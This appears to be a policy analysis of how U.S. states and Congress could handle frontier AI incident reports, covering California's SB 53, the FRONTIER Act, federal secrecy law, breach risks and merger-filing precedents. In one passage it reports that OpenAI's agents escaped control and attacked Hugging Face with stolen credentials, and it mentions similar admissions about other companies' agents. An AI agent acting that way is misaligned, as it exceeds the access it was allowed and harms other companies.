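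California would keep the power to sue, because a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. However, the attorney general would have difficulty noticing that a developer had failed to file a federal report, because California would not receive the reports that are filed on time either. The state would have to hear about the failure from an employee, a journalist or the federal office, or use a right of access such as the FRONTIER Act's opt-in.

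A guidance document can qualify even if federal officials treat it as voluntary. California would then make the guidance legally enforceable for a developer that chose to follow it. This could be useful while Congress is deadlocked, if the guidance is precise enough for a court to tell whether a developer followed it.

Deemed compliance covers only section 22757.13, which deals with incidents. Large developers would still have to send California their internal-use summaries and publish their safety frameworks, because section 22757.12 imposes those duties. Section 22757.13 also includes the 24-hour warning to police or other authorities, so before designating a federal law, the office would need to check that the law requires an equally fast warning. Otherwise, local responders might learn of an emergency too late.

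If the federal law no longer meets the conditions, the office must revoke the designation. This protects California against a repeal, although a developer might claim that it remained in compliance until the revocation took effect. Neglect is harder to address because the conditions concern the federal law's requirements and purpose. They might still be met if Congress left the reporting duty in place but the federal office lost its staff and stopped reading the reports. California could presumably withdraw the designation anyway, since it never had to make one, but SB 53 would not require it to.

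The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify as an equivalent law, since its deadline is shorter and its definition of an incident is broader. But its preemption clause might override California's reporting duty altogether, which would leave deemed compliance with no purpose. Deemed compliance would be most useful if Congress required federal incident reports without preempting the state laws.

Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier AI, so the Office of Emergency Services has had no federal statute to designate. It could have designated a guidance document by regulation, but there is no confirmation that it has. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison does not discuss deemed compliance in any of the three states, so it does not show whether New York and Illinois have a similar clause. If they do not, a designation by California would spare a developer only one of its three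 state incident reports. It would still set a precedent. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### What the filings have produced

California's law has been in force since January 2026, but no count of incident reports seems to be available, and no official one is due yet. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. From the same date, the attorney general must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed.

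The yearly reports may not reveal much, because they must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models above the threshold, so even a short description of an incident could identify the developer. Officials may therefore publish little more than totals.

The year's best-known incident, OpenAI's Hugging Face hack, apparently fell outside SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of the death or injury that the law requires in such cases, and nothing suggested damage above its $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but it covers a model that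 deceives its own developer, and using stolen credentials against another company is not clearly that.

Hugging Face publicly reported on 16 July that an unknown party was attacking it, and within a week OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. The attorneys general cited these events in their letter, along with admissions by Anthropic and Meta about their own agents. California's mandatory reporting system apparently did not require anyone to report the attack to the state. A broader federal definition would have helped California more than its separate filing did.

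A state can correct such a mistake without waiting for Congress, and OpenAI has asked California to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. In the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring and stronger cybersecurity but does not mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds. California's legislators would have to add that duty if they wanted to hear about similar incidents in the future.

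Enforcement appears to be at an early stage. Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026), citing Politico, reported that by late September New York was investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers, while California was examining the Hugging Face incident and speeding up the application of its new AI safety laws. It mentioned no lawsuit under SB 53. New York's investigation cannot have come from incident reports under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April summary from Mondaq, a legal news service. The investigation presumably rests on ordinary consumer law, which New York would keep under any of the federal proposals.

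There is little public evidence so far about how well separate filing works, partly because legislators chose to make the reports confidential and to put off the first official summary for a year. A developer may have sent California an alarming report that the public knows nothing about. But there is no public example yet of a state preventing harm, or penalizing a developer, because of a report it received under one of these laws.

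### Conflicting definitions and repeated work

Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that states may define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure what to do. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they need to do so. Companies can find it very difficult to obey both rules.

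Frontier reporting laws do not conflict in this way. A developer does not break California law by filing a report in New York, and it can satisfy all three states by using the shortest deadline and the broadest definition. But it will then send some states information that their laws do not require, and a state may give less protection to a report that a developer volunteers than to one that its law requires, as California's exemption shows.

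The differences could grow as more states pass laws. CSIS examined further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and found that the thresholds in American definitions of catastrophic risk range from 50 to 100 deaths. If one state used the lower figure and another the higher, a developer's lawyers would have to estimate casualties before they knew where to file, which would waste time in the first three days after an accident. A developer could avoid this by reporting to every state whenever it was in doubt, and a sensible legal department would probably do so anyway.

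California's SB 53 includes some precautions against diverging from federal law. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and its recommendations must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Legislators evidently saw little point in letting cities and counties write different rules. Members of Congress can make much the same argument for uniform rules across states.

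Repeated filings are likely to cost companies of this size little. Duplication also has some value when a report concerns a dangerous accident, because an official in Albany or Sacramento may notice a report that a federal official overlooks.

### Who would read the reports

A more serious objection is that state offices may not understand what they receive. SB 53 orders the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not require it to employ anyone who knows how AI models work. Judging a summary of biological risk from an unreleased model requires some knowledge of both biology and machine learning, and people with both can earn far more at the companies that write the summaries.

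The attorneys general seem to recognize the problem, since they want federal experts to lead the oversight of safety testing. But the federal government may not have enough of them either. Keith reported that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. If neither level of government is well staffed, splitting the few specialists among several state offices would probably make the problem worse.

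How much technical expertise a state needs depends on the document. An incident report is a few paragraphs long, and an emergency official can act on a report that a model has disabled a hospital's computers without advanced technical training. The official does need to learn quickly which hospital is affected, which makes California's 15-day deadline harder to defend than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. Internal-use summaries are more technical, and few states could analyze them alone. Several states could share one team of analysts, but California's sharing clause does not mention other states, so its legislators would be wise to amend it before joining such an arrangement.

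### Sending each state the same form

As a compromise, states could still require separate filings but accept the federal form in place of their own. A developer would complete one federal form and send a copy to each state that required it. A few states already handle merger notices this way. The developer would do most of the work once, and each state would receive the report directly, so a slow or unwilling federal office could not delay or withhold it.

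The change would be easy for incident reports. SB 53 requires the same details as the FRONTIER Act, plus a short and plain statement describing the incident. Adding a box for that statement to the federal form would meet California's requirements, and a copy sent within 72 hours would meet the deadline in all three states.

California could probably adopt this approach without a new law. The Office of Emergency Services sets up the reporting channel and could accept the federal form there. It could also refuse to designate any federal law that did not give the state a copy, since SB 53 allows such designations but does not require them. A state with no frontier AI law, such as Utah, would have to pass a short statute requiring developers to send the copy.

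The FRONTIER Act might block a state law requiring developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning incident reporting. A state could reply that forwarding an existing document adds no substantive obligation. That argument is reasonable, but a developer would have a fair chance of defeating it in court. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly allowing states to require copies.

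States would lose some of their freedom to ask different questions. They could recover part of it with a one-page supplement, as long as they kept it from becoming a second form. They would also have to prepare for the federal form to disappear. If a state's statute referred to whatever form was currently in use, a federal repeal would leave developers with nothing to copy. The duty to file could continue if the statute instead referred to the form as it stood on a fixed date.

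Even if developers filed separately with each state, documents they do not write, such as assessments by independent verification organizations, would still have to come from the federal office or the assessor. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft and may fall under a different public-records law. That risk seems worth taking for a brief incident notice, because a state may need to act within hours. It is much harder to justify for a detailed account of how a developer guards its model weights, which few state officials would need to read in full.

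## Reports kept in federal hands

Congress could also have developers report to one federal office and give the states no routine right to read the reports. Federal officials could still warn a governor about a particular danger or help a state prosecutor with a case, but they would decide when to help and how much to reveal. States without their own reporting laws would depend completely on federal officials for this information.

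### The case against routine sharing

An AI catastrophe would probably affect more than one state. If thieves copied a model's weights from a data center in Texas, they could use the model to attack hospitals in Ohio or sell it to a foreign intelligence service. The federal government could respond with spies, sanctions and diplomacy. The attorney general of a state with neither the data center nor the hospitals could do little with a report of the theft except sue the developer, which the federal government could also do.

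Sharing would also give thieves more places to steal the reports from. Every state that opted in would hold the same documents about the same few companies, so a thief would need to break into only the most poorly guarded office. By contrast, a state tax office holds the records of its own taxpayers, so a thief who wanted the whole country's records would have to break into many offices.

Suppose each office holding the reports has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, independent of the others. If only the federal office holds them, the yearly chance that someone steals them is 1 percent. If California, New York and Illinois also hold copies, it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. With all fifty states, it is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and real offices often buy the same software and so share its weaknesses, which would make the total lower.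 But each additional copy still raises the risk, most of all when it goes to a careless office.

The remaining argument is that developers would be less candid if states could read their reports. A developer must report an incident regardless of who will read the report, but it has considerable freedom in how much it explains. For example, an engineer's guess that the company had ignored an early warning would help a safety official prevent another incident, but it would also help a prosecutor seek penalties for this one. The company's lawyers would probably remove the guess if fifty state attorneys general could read it.

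Some of what the federal government learns comes from developers who could stop cooperating. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company might share less with the center if it expected state prosecutors to see the results.

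Aviation offers a precedent for protecting candor. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. Pilots can be frank because NASA has no power to punish them. The AI office in the FRONTIER Act would lack this independence, since the federal government could sue a developer over the same violations that a state could. Keeping the reports from the states would mean fewer potential opponents could read them, but the federal government, which has the most resources, would still have access.

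Congress could protect candor more directly by letting state officials read a developer's analysis of what went wrong but barring every government, including the federal one, from using that analysis to seek a penalty. Prosecutors would then have to prove a violation from other evidence. No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers write less when more officials read their reports, so the size of the problem is unknown. It is likely to be small for a notice that gives only the date and nature of an incident, and larger for an account of its causes.

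### Who holds this view

No prominent official or company appears to have made this whole argument in public. The Trump administration has come closest, because it treats AI development as a federal matter.

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump called for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones." Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order does not specify what developers would report or who could read it. "Disclosure" could mean publication, in which case state officials would see the same information as everyone else.

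The FCC had to wait for the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state AI laws, which was due by 11 March 2026. It then had 90 days to open the proceeding, which meant 9 June at the latest if the list was on time. FCC chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the assignment in a statement quoted in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*. He objected to excessive state regulation but did not mention access to the reports. There is no confirmation that the FCC has adopted a standard. In November, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: the order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission.

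The order's objection to some state reporting laws is based on free speech, not security. The order required the Commerce Department's list to include laws that might compel developers to report information in violation of the First Amendment. A developer could raise the same objection to a federal reporting law, since the First Amendment also binds Congress.

The administration used the security argument in March, when the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications." This supports the claim that catastrophic risk is a federal task. But the recommendation is also about who should make the rules, and a state could read federal reports without making rules of its own.

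The framework does not propose mandatory reports. The White House wanted national security agencies to understand the most capable models, partly by consulting the developers, and it asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The FRONTIER Act proposes an Under Secretary who would receive reports and write rules on auditing, which would fit poorly with that request. The administration's position in March was therefore closer to requiring few reports than to requiring reports that only federal officials could read.

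Technology companies liked the framework, but for other reasons. They praised the White House for urging Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Matt Schruers, whose trade group wants a single national standard, said that day that a restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge," Broadband Breakfast reported. Neither response was about who reads developers' reports, and a single standard could still let states read them.

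The June draft of the House bill gave the industry a chance to object to sharing reports with the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that developers would have had to send incident reports to both federal and state regulators, though other accounts mention only the federal center. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner. But no developer or trade group seems to have publicly asked Congress to keep the reports from the states. The sponsors collected comments by email, so companies may have asked privately.

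A little evidence suggests that large developers accept disclosure in general. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He was not discussing state access, so his remark doesn't establish what developers would think of it.

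### Secrecy under the Defense Production Act

A version of this arrangement already exists in the Defense Production Act, the basis of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Section 705(d), found in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, restricts disclosure of information that the President demands from companies under section 705. If the President deems the information confidential, or the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense." Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

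The rule applies if the company requests confidentiality, whether or not the information is sensitive. If the developer in the invented example had filed under the 2024 proposal and asked for confidentiality, the rule would have covered the whole report. But it restricts only information that the federal government obtained under section 705, so it would not stop the developer from giving a copy directly to a state.

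Whether the Commerce Department could give a copy of a report to a state that promised to keep it secret depends mainly on the word "disclosed." Congress wrote "published or disclosed," and "disclosed" would add little to "published" if it meant only release to the public. In ordinary English, an official who gives a confidential file to another government has disclosed it.

The best argument for sharing comes from the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981). The department was interpreting an older export law with almost the same wording, under which information could not be "published or disclosed" unless the Secretary of Commerce found that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. The department's lawyers conceded that this wording could be read as a complete ban on sharing the information outside Commerce. But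 they found in the congressional debates that members had worried about competitors learning companies' secrets, and they concluded that Commerce could share the information with other federal agencies.

The lawyers' reasoning is much weaker when applied to a state. They relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which authorizes federal agencies to share information with one another and makes the receiving agency's staff subject to the same penalties for leaks. The opinion did not discuss the states. It did discuss 18 U.S.C. 1905, a criminal law that bars federal employees from revealing trade secrets unless a law authorizes it. A Commerce official who sent a training-run report to California's government would need authorization from a law other than the Paperwork Reduction Act.

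A repealed paragraph of section 705 supports arguments both for and against sharing. From 1953 to 1992 it barred officials from disclosing certain price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency," with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A supporter of sharing could argue that Congress named other agencies when it meant to exclude them, so the ordinary rule must allow sharing with them. An opponent could reply that Congress clearly considered giving a file to another agency to be disclosure. The opponent's argument is stronger for states, since nothing in the paragraph suggests that Congress expected them to receive anything.

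Congress has since written a clearer exception in the same chapter of the U.S. Code. Section 4588 allows the Secretary in charge to give information to "any domestic governmental entity" when national security requires it, subject to confidentiality. A state agency fits that description. Section 705(d) has no such clause, and a cautious official who faced a year in prison for guessing wrong would probably refuse to share.

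The President could still authorize sharing the reports with states. The 1981 opinion treated the power to release information publicly as including the lesser power to share it with particular agencies, and the lawyers saw no obstacle to a decision covering a whole class of documents. President Carter had issued such a decision for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. By that reasoning, a President could share all reports of attacks on data centers with the states, provided that withholding them would harm national defense. That might be true if state police had to guard the data centers, but it would be very hard to show if a state attorney general wanted the reports to enforce a consumer protection law.

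If a state asked Commerce today for what the department kept from its January 2024 survey of AI developers, the state would therefore probably get nothing without the President's help. The Act could also expire soon. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap law signed on 3 September extended defense production programs again, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported. That law funds the government only until 11 December, and if the extension ends on the same day, Congress will have to renew the Act within a week of 4 December. Section 705 allows the President to collect information for two years after the Act expires, but the section is also subject to the expiry clause, so a lapse would leave developers and officials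 unsure of their duties.

### Secrecy under the export-control law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a similar rule in section 4820(h), *Enforcement*, of the U.S. Code. The two rules differ in ways that matter to a state.

| | Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Export Control Reform Act, section 4820(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Whatever the President deems confidential or the company asks to keep confidential | Information from export licensing, reporting requirements, investigations and other operations under the Act |
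| What officials may not do | Publish or disclose it | Disclose it to the public |
| Who can allow release | The President | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What that person must find | Withholding is contrary to the interest of national defense | Release is in the national interest |
| Recipients named in the rule | None | Congress, the Government Accountability Office and federal agencies |

If Commerce collected training-run reports under the export-control law, a state would have a better chance of receiving them. Officials could argue that a confidential transfer to a state attorney general is not a public disclosure. They could also ask the Secretary to find that sharing was in the national interest, a broader standard than national defense that does not require proof that secrecy would do harm.

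Congress named the bodies that may receive the information and did not include the states. An official would need legal authority to reveal trade secrets. A state's public-records law could also be an obstacle. According to a House committee report that the Department of Justice quoted in 1981, a ban on public disclosure allows agencies to share information with each other unless sharing "would inexorably lead to a violation of that prohibition." The committee was writing about federal agencies, but the same principle would make it difficult to send a report to a state that had to publish it.

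On the most reasonable reading, a state could receive a training-run report under the export-control law if the Secretary of Commerce approved, and under the Defense Production Act only if the President did. Neither law gives the state a right to demand one. Neither rule would cover reports filed under the FRONTIER Act, because each protects only information obtained under its own statute. Congress would have to write new terms for those reports, and it could use a clause like section 4588 if it wanted to let federal officials decide whether to share them.

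### Two government breaches

Federal reporting systems can be broken into, though supporters of federal custody assume that the federal government would keep the reports safer than the states would. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, someone broke into the system that chemical plants used to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the government on computer security. The plants had filed lists of dangerous chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses and plans for guarding their sites. These filings are much like a developer's account of how it protects its model weights.

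The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Ivanti had announced serious flaws in such devices on 10 January, and on 19 January CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect theirs. The intruder installed a hidden program for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days. In June, CISA told the affected companies that it had found no sign of anyone taking data or getting past the device, and that the files were encrypted with keys the intruder could not reach. It still classed the intrusion as a major incident, a federal category for breaches that may affect 100,000 people or more.

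South Carolina's Department of Revenue had a much worse outcome in 2012, when an attacker took the Social Security numbers of about 3.8 million taxpayers and 1.9 million of their dependents, along with details of 3.3 million bank accounts. On 13 August the attacker emailed a malicious link to several employees, and at least one clicked on it. According to Mandiant, the security company the state hired to investigate, the attacker probably stole an employee's username and password this way, then logged in remotely and copied the department's databases in mid-September. The department did not require a second proof of identity for remote access. The state learned of the theft from the US Secret Service on 10 October.

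The Social Security numbers were not encrypted. Governor Nikki Haley said the state had followed the standards of the Internal Revenue Service, which did not require encryption. If Congress shares AI reports with the states, it should specify how states must protect them, because a state might do no more than federal rules require.

These cases show that both levels of government can fail to protect their files, and that encryption can keep an intrusion from becoming a disaster. But two incidents twelve years apart don't show which level fails more often, and a different choice of cases would leave a different impression. In 2015, for example, the federal Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Neither breach began with one government giving its files to another, so these cases also don't show how much risk a new recipient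 adds.

Despite this evidence, it still holds that more copies of the reports give thieves more targets, but this favors federal custody less clearly than it first appears to. If Congress kept the federal reports secret but left the three state reporting laws standing, those states would still collect their own reports, and thieves would have just as many offices to attack. Federal custody improves security only if Congress also stops the states from collecting their own reports. Congress would then have to persuade the states to give up both those reports and any right to see the federal ones.

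### Access without copies

The federal office could reduce the risk without shutting the states out by letting an attorney general's staff read a report under supervision in a federal building and take away only approved notes. The state would then have no copy that could be stolen. This would suit a quarterly summary or an independent assessment, since neither is urgent. It would work badly during a cyberattack, when state officials might have a few hours to protect a hospital and no time to travel.

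A read-only website would be faster, but it would bring back some of the risk. If each of the fifty attorneys general had two authorized readers, the system would have 100 accounts, and a thief could get in through any of them. The federal office could require a physical security key for each login, limit how many pages a reader can open in a day and display the reader's name across every page. Someone could still photograph the screen, though the name would help investigators trace the leak.

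The office could also log every visit. A log deters honest officials from browsing and helps investigators after a theft, but it does not stop a thief who logs in as a real employee, as the South Carolina attacker did. Someone also has to read the log promptly. In South Carolina, about four weeks passed between the copying and the Secret Service's warning, which would be far too long if the stolen file explained how to reach a model's weights.

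Releasing only some fields would probably do the most good, because it keeps the most dangerous details out of state offices altogether. Officials could divide the invented report in this way:

- **Computing total.** Every participating state could receive it, perhaps as a range, since its main value to an outsider is commercial.
- **Site and layout.** Emergency officials in the state where the cluster stands could receive the address and a contact number, but not the layout.
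- **Protection of the weights.** State officials could inspect this section under supervision if they had a specific reason, and no state would keep a copy.
- **Test results.** States could receive the conclusion, such as a finding that the model gives real help with cyberattacks, without the prompts and methods that produced it.

The federal office would have to decide what to leave out, and it could protect a developer by withholding an embarrassing result as a security detail. Congress could limit this by listing the fields in the statute and letting a state ask a judge to review a refusal in private. It could also have developers put their analysis of an incident's causes in a separate part of the form. The states would then receive the facts they needed in an emergency, and an engineer could explain the company's mistakes without sending the explanation directly to prosecutors in all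 fifty states.

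## Would the reports reach the states?

A single federal filing can replace state filings only if the federal office passes the reports on to the states. A state that receives nothing can go to court if the law provides that the agency "shall" share reports. If the law provides only that the agency "may" share them, officials can refuse, and judges will rarely overrule that decision.

Antitrust law has one clause that allows a federal agency to share information with states and another that requires it. *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, describes both. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "may disclose" companies' confidential information to a state law enforcement agency that promises to keep it secret. The Justice Department "shall" open its investigative files to a state attorney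 general who asks, "to the extent permitted by law." The judges noted that two other appeals courts had held that no court could review the FTC's decision on whether to share.

The Justice Department's duty is firmer, but its last six words limit it considerably. A lower court had read the clause to let the department give states the notices that companies file before a merger. The Second Circuit disagreed, because another section of the law kept those notices secret. Exceptions can therefore weaken a duty to share, and an AI reporting law could easily have several.

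### A right to receive without a duty to send

The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports, but no clause orders the Under Secretary to send them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, reflects this by stating that the bill "requires" developers to report incidents and "permits" attorneys general to opt in. Once opt-in rules existed, a court would probably find an implied duty to send the reports, because a right to receive them would mean little if nobody had to provide them.

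An Under Secretary who was reluctant to share reports with a state could still cite section 4(g)(3) of the bill before the US House of Representatives, which requires the office to limit access to incident reports and risk summaries to "only personnel with a specific need to know." An official could decide that a state's investigators did not need to know about a particular theft, or that they were not "personnel" at all. The opt-in clause should prevail because it deals specifically with the states, but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding half a sentence.

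The bill is much stricter with developers. A large developer must send its redacted audit to every opted-in attorney general within 30 days of receiving it, and a very large developer must do the same with an IVO's assessment. But the bill imposes this firm deadline only for documents that the developer must also publish.

All of this depends on opt-in rules that the Under Secretary "may" issue. Without them, there might be no opted-in attorneys general, so developers would have nobody to send the copies to and no state could sue under the Act. Section 9 would still stop states from creating new reporting duties, because it applies whether or not the federal office shares anything. Even a cooperative office would probably need months to write the rules, since the bill requires public notice and comment.

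An attorney general could try to opt in by letter before the rules are written. The rules are supposed to cover the "form, manner, and procedures" of opting in, which suggests that the right itself comes from the statute. The US Tax Court drew a similar distinction in *Estate of Neumann v. Commissioner* (1996). It applied a tax although the Treasury had not written the regulations for it, reasoning that they would have governed how the tax applied, not whether it did. The Under Secretary could reply that states may opt in only "pursuant to the regulations," and no regulations exist. A judge might accept either argument, so a state would be unwise to rely on the letter.

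One channel bypasses the Under Secretary, because an IVO can refer a developer's violation directly to the opted-in attorneys general. But the bill provides only that an IVO "may" do so, and one that hopes the developer will hire it again has a reason not to.

### What a state could do if nothing arrived

An attorney general could file a FOIA request, as any member of the public can. The agency would have 20 working days to decide, and 10 more in unusual circumstances. If a state requested a report of a stolen model the day after the developer filed it, the answer would be due about four weeks later and could be a refusal. The bill also exempts IVO assessments from FOIA.

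FOIA is a poor way for a state to get a confidential copy of a report, even when the request succeeds. An agency generally can't release a record to a state attorney general under FOIA and then refuse it to a newspaper.

The state could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff in such a suit must identify a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to keep off-road vehicles out of parts of Utah that might become protected wilderness. The bureau had a legal duty not to let the land deteriorate in ways that would make it unsuitable for wilderness protection. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the statute let the bureau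 decide how to protect the land.

Under that test, a state could not force the Under Secretary to write opt-in rules, because the bill permits such rules but does not require them. A state that had opted in under existing rules would have a better case, since sending one report to one office is a discrete action. The state would still have to show that the law required the Under Secretary to send the report, and the bill only implies that requirement.

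Because the statute sets no deadline, a federal court would probably ask whether the delay was reasonable, using the test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). Courts tolerate less delay when lives are at stake, but they also consider the agency's other work. A judge might accept a delay of several weeks, by which time a warning about a cyberattack would be useless.

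A deadline would not guarantee that states received unredacted assessments either. The Supreme Court said in the Utah case that a court can order an agency to act by a certain date but cannot dictate a decision that the law leaves to the agency. If Congress required opt-in rules within 180 days, a state could sue on day 181 and win. But the Under Secretary could comply by issuing rules that gave states only redacted assessments, and the state would have to bring a different lawsuit to challenge those rules.

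States could also petition the Under Secretary to write the rules. An agency must answer such a petition, and courts can review a refusal, though they give the agency wide latitude. In the best-known success, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), 12 states helped overturn the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The ruling came more than seven years after environmental groups filed the original petition in 1999.

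A state can use these remedies only if it notices that a report is missing. Risk summaries normally arrive every three months, so a gap would be obvious. Incident reports have no schedule, so an attorney general who receives none can't tell whether developers reported no incidents or the federal office stopped forwarding the reports. The Under Secretary would have to give Congress yearly totals from January 2028. If the totals became public and showed five incidents when a state had received three reports, the state would know that two were missing, though perhaps a year too late to use them.

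### How Congress could make sharing reliable

The simplest fix is a deadline. Congress could provide that the Under Secretary "shall" send each incident report to every opted-in attorney general within 24 hours of receiving it. It could let attorneys general opt in by letter. This would give states the discrete, required action they need under the Supreme Court's test. The office could also send states a weekly list of the reports it had received, even when the list was empty, so that they would notice if anything was missing.

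Having developers send copies of the federal form directly to the states would work better. If a copy did not arrive, the state could sue the company for a penalty instead of asking a judge to order a federal agency to act. The federal office could no longer remove dangerous details first, but a short incident notice would have few of them.

Congress could also let state reporting duties resume if the sharing stopped. Section 9 would block a state's incident-reporting law only while the federal office was sharing its reports with the state. California's deemed-compliance rule for incident reports has a weaker version of this safeguard, which depends on what federal law requires rather than on whether the state receives any reports.

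A clause that revives the state reporting duty when federal sharing fails needs a trigger that the federal office does not control. If the Under Secretary had to certify the failure, that would probably never happen. The clause could instead let a state attorney general publish a notice after a missed deadline. The state duty would then return 30 days later unless the reports arrived, because developers would need that time to prepare.

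Even so, the revival clause would work slowly. Suppose the federal office stopped forwarding reports on 1 May and the states noticed when no quarterly summaries had arrived by the end of June. If they gave notice on 1 July, the state duties would return on 31 July, 91 days after the reports stopped. The clause also wouldn't help Utah, which has no frontier reporting law to revive. It would work best as a threat, because it would give an administration that wanted one national system a reason to keep forwarding the reports.

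Trahan's rewrite is unfinished, so there is still time to add these clauses. Even if her version leaves stricter state laws in place, states without such laws would still need a reliable right of access.

### Merger filings

States have been trying for more than forty years to obtain the notices that companies file with the federal government before large mergers. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires these companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to challenge the merger. State attorneys general can also sue to block a merger, but the Act did not give them the notices.

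In early 1984, the attorneys general of Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island asked the FTC for material on Texaco's $10.1 billion purchase of Getty Oil. The Justice Department had always refused states such access, but the FTC's general counsels had granted it before. This time the commissioners voted three to two against sharing. The Act barred the FTC from making merger filings "public," and the majority thought that this ruled out giving them to a state, even in confidence.

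A federal judge in Connecticut sided with the states, but the Second Circuit reversed his decision in August 1985. The appeals court admitted the wording was unclear. It relied partly on an exception that let Congress see the filings, which would have been unnecessary if officials outside the two agencies did not count as the public. The judges also thought the Act's short waiting periods left no room for state review, and they doubted that Congress wanted "fifty state attorneys general sitting as oversight committees" over federal merger decisions.

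The Fifth Circuit had already rejected the same argument in *Mattox v. FTC* (1985), when the Texas attorney general sought Chevron's merger filing and promised to keep it confidential. Both the Fifth and Second Circuits took Congress's silence about the states as a reason to exclude them. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by naming the attorneys general. But even if the states had won in 1985, they might not have received the documents. The Second Circuit pointed out that the FTC could have gained the discretion to share them and then declined to do so.

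The states turned to the companies, and in 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General drew up a voluntary compact under which merging companies could give the states a copy of their federal filing. In return, participating states agreed not to issue their own subpoenas during the federal waiting period. The federal agencies adopted a similar approach in the 1990s. Under the FTC's 1998 *Protocol for Coordination in Merger Investigations*, companies can waive their right to secrecy so that federal and state investigators can work from the same documents. An agency that learns of a leak must promptly tell the others.

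According to Competition Policy International, an antitrust journal, this joint review can be efficient when the companies handle it well. But the companies often struggle to get the states to match the confidentiality that federal law guarantees. They sign waivers anyway because a state could delay the deal with its own subpoenas or lawsuit. An AI developer whose model has just escaped its control has no deal to close, so it has much less reason to volunteer a copy of its report to fifty states.

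States have recently begun to require copies of federal merger filings. In 2024 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, approved the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act. In states that adopt it, a company that files a federal merger notice must send the form to the state's attorney general at the same time if its main office is in the state, or if its sales there of the goods or services involved are at least 20 percent of the federal filing threshold. In 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million, so the sales requirement was about $25.3 million. A company that fails to send the form risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

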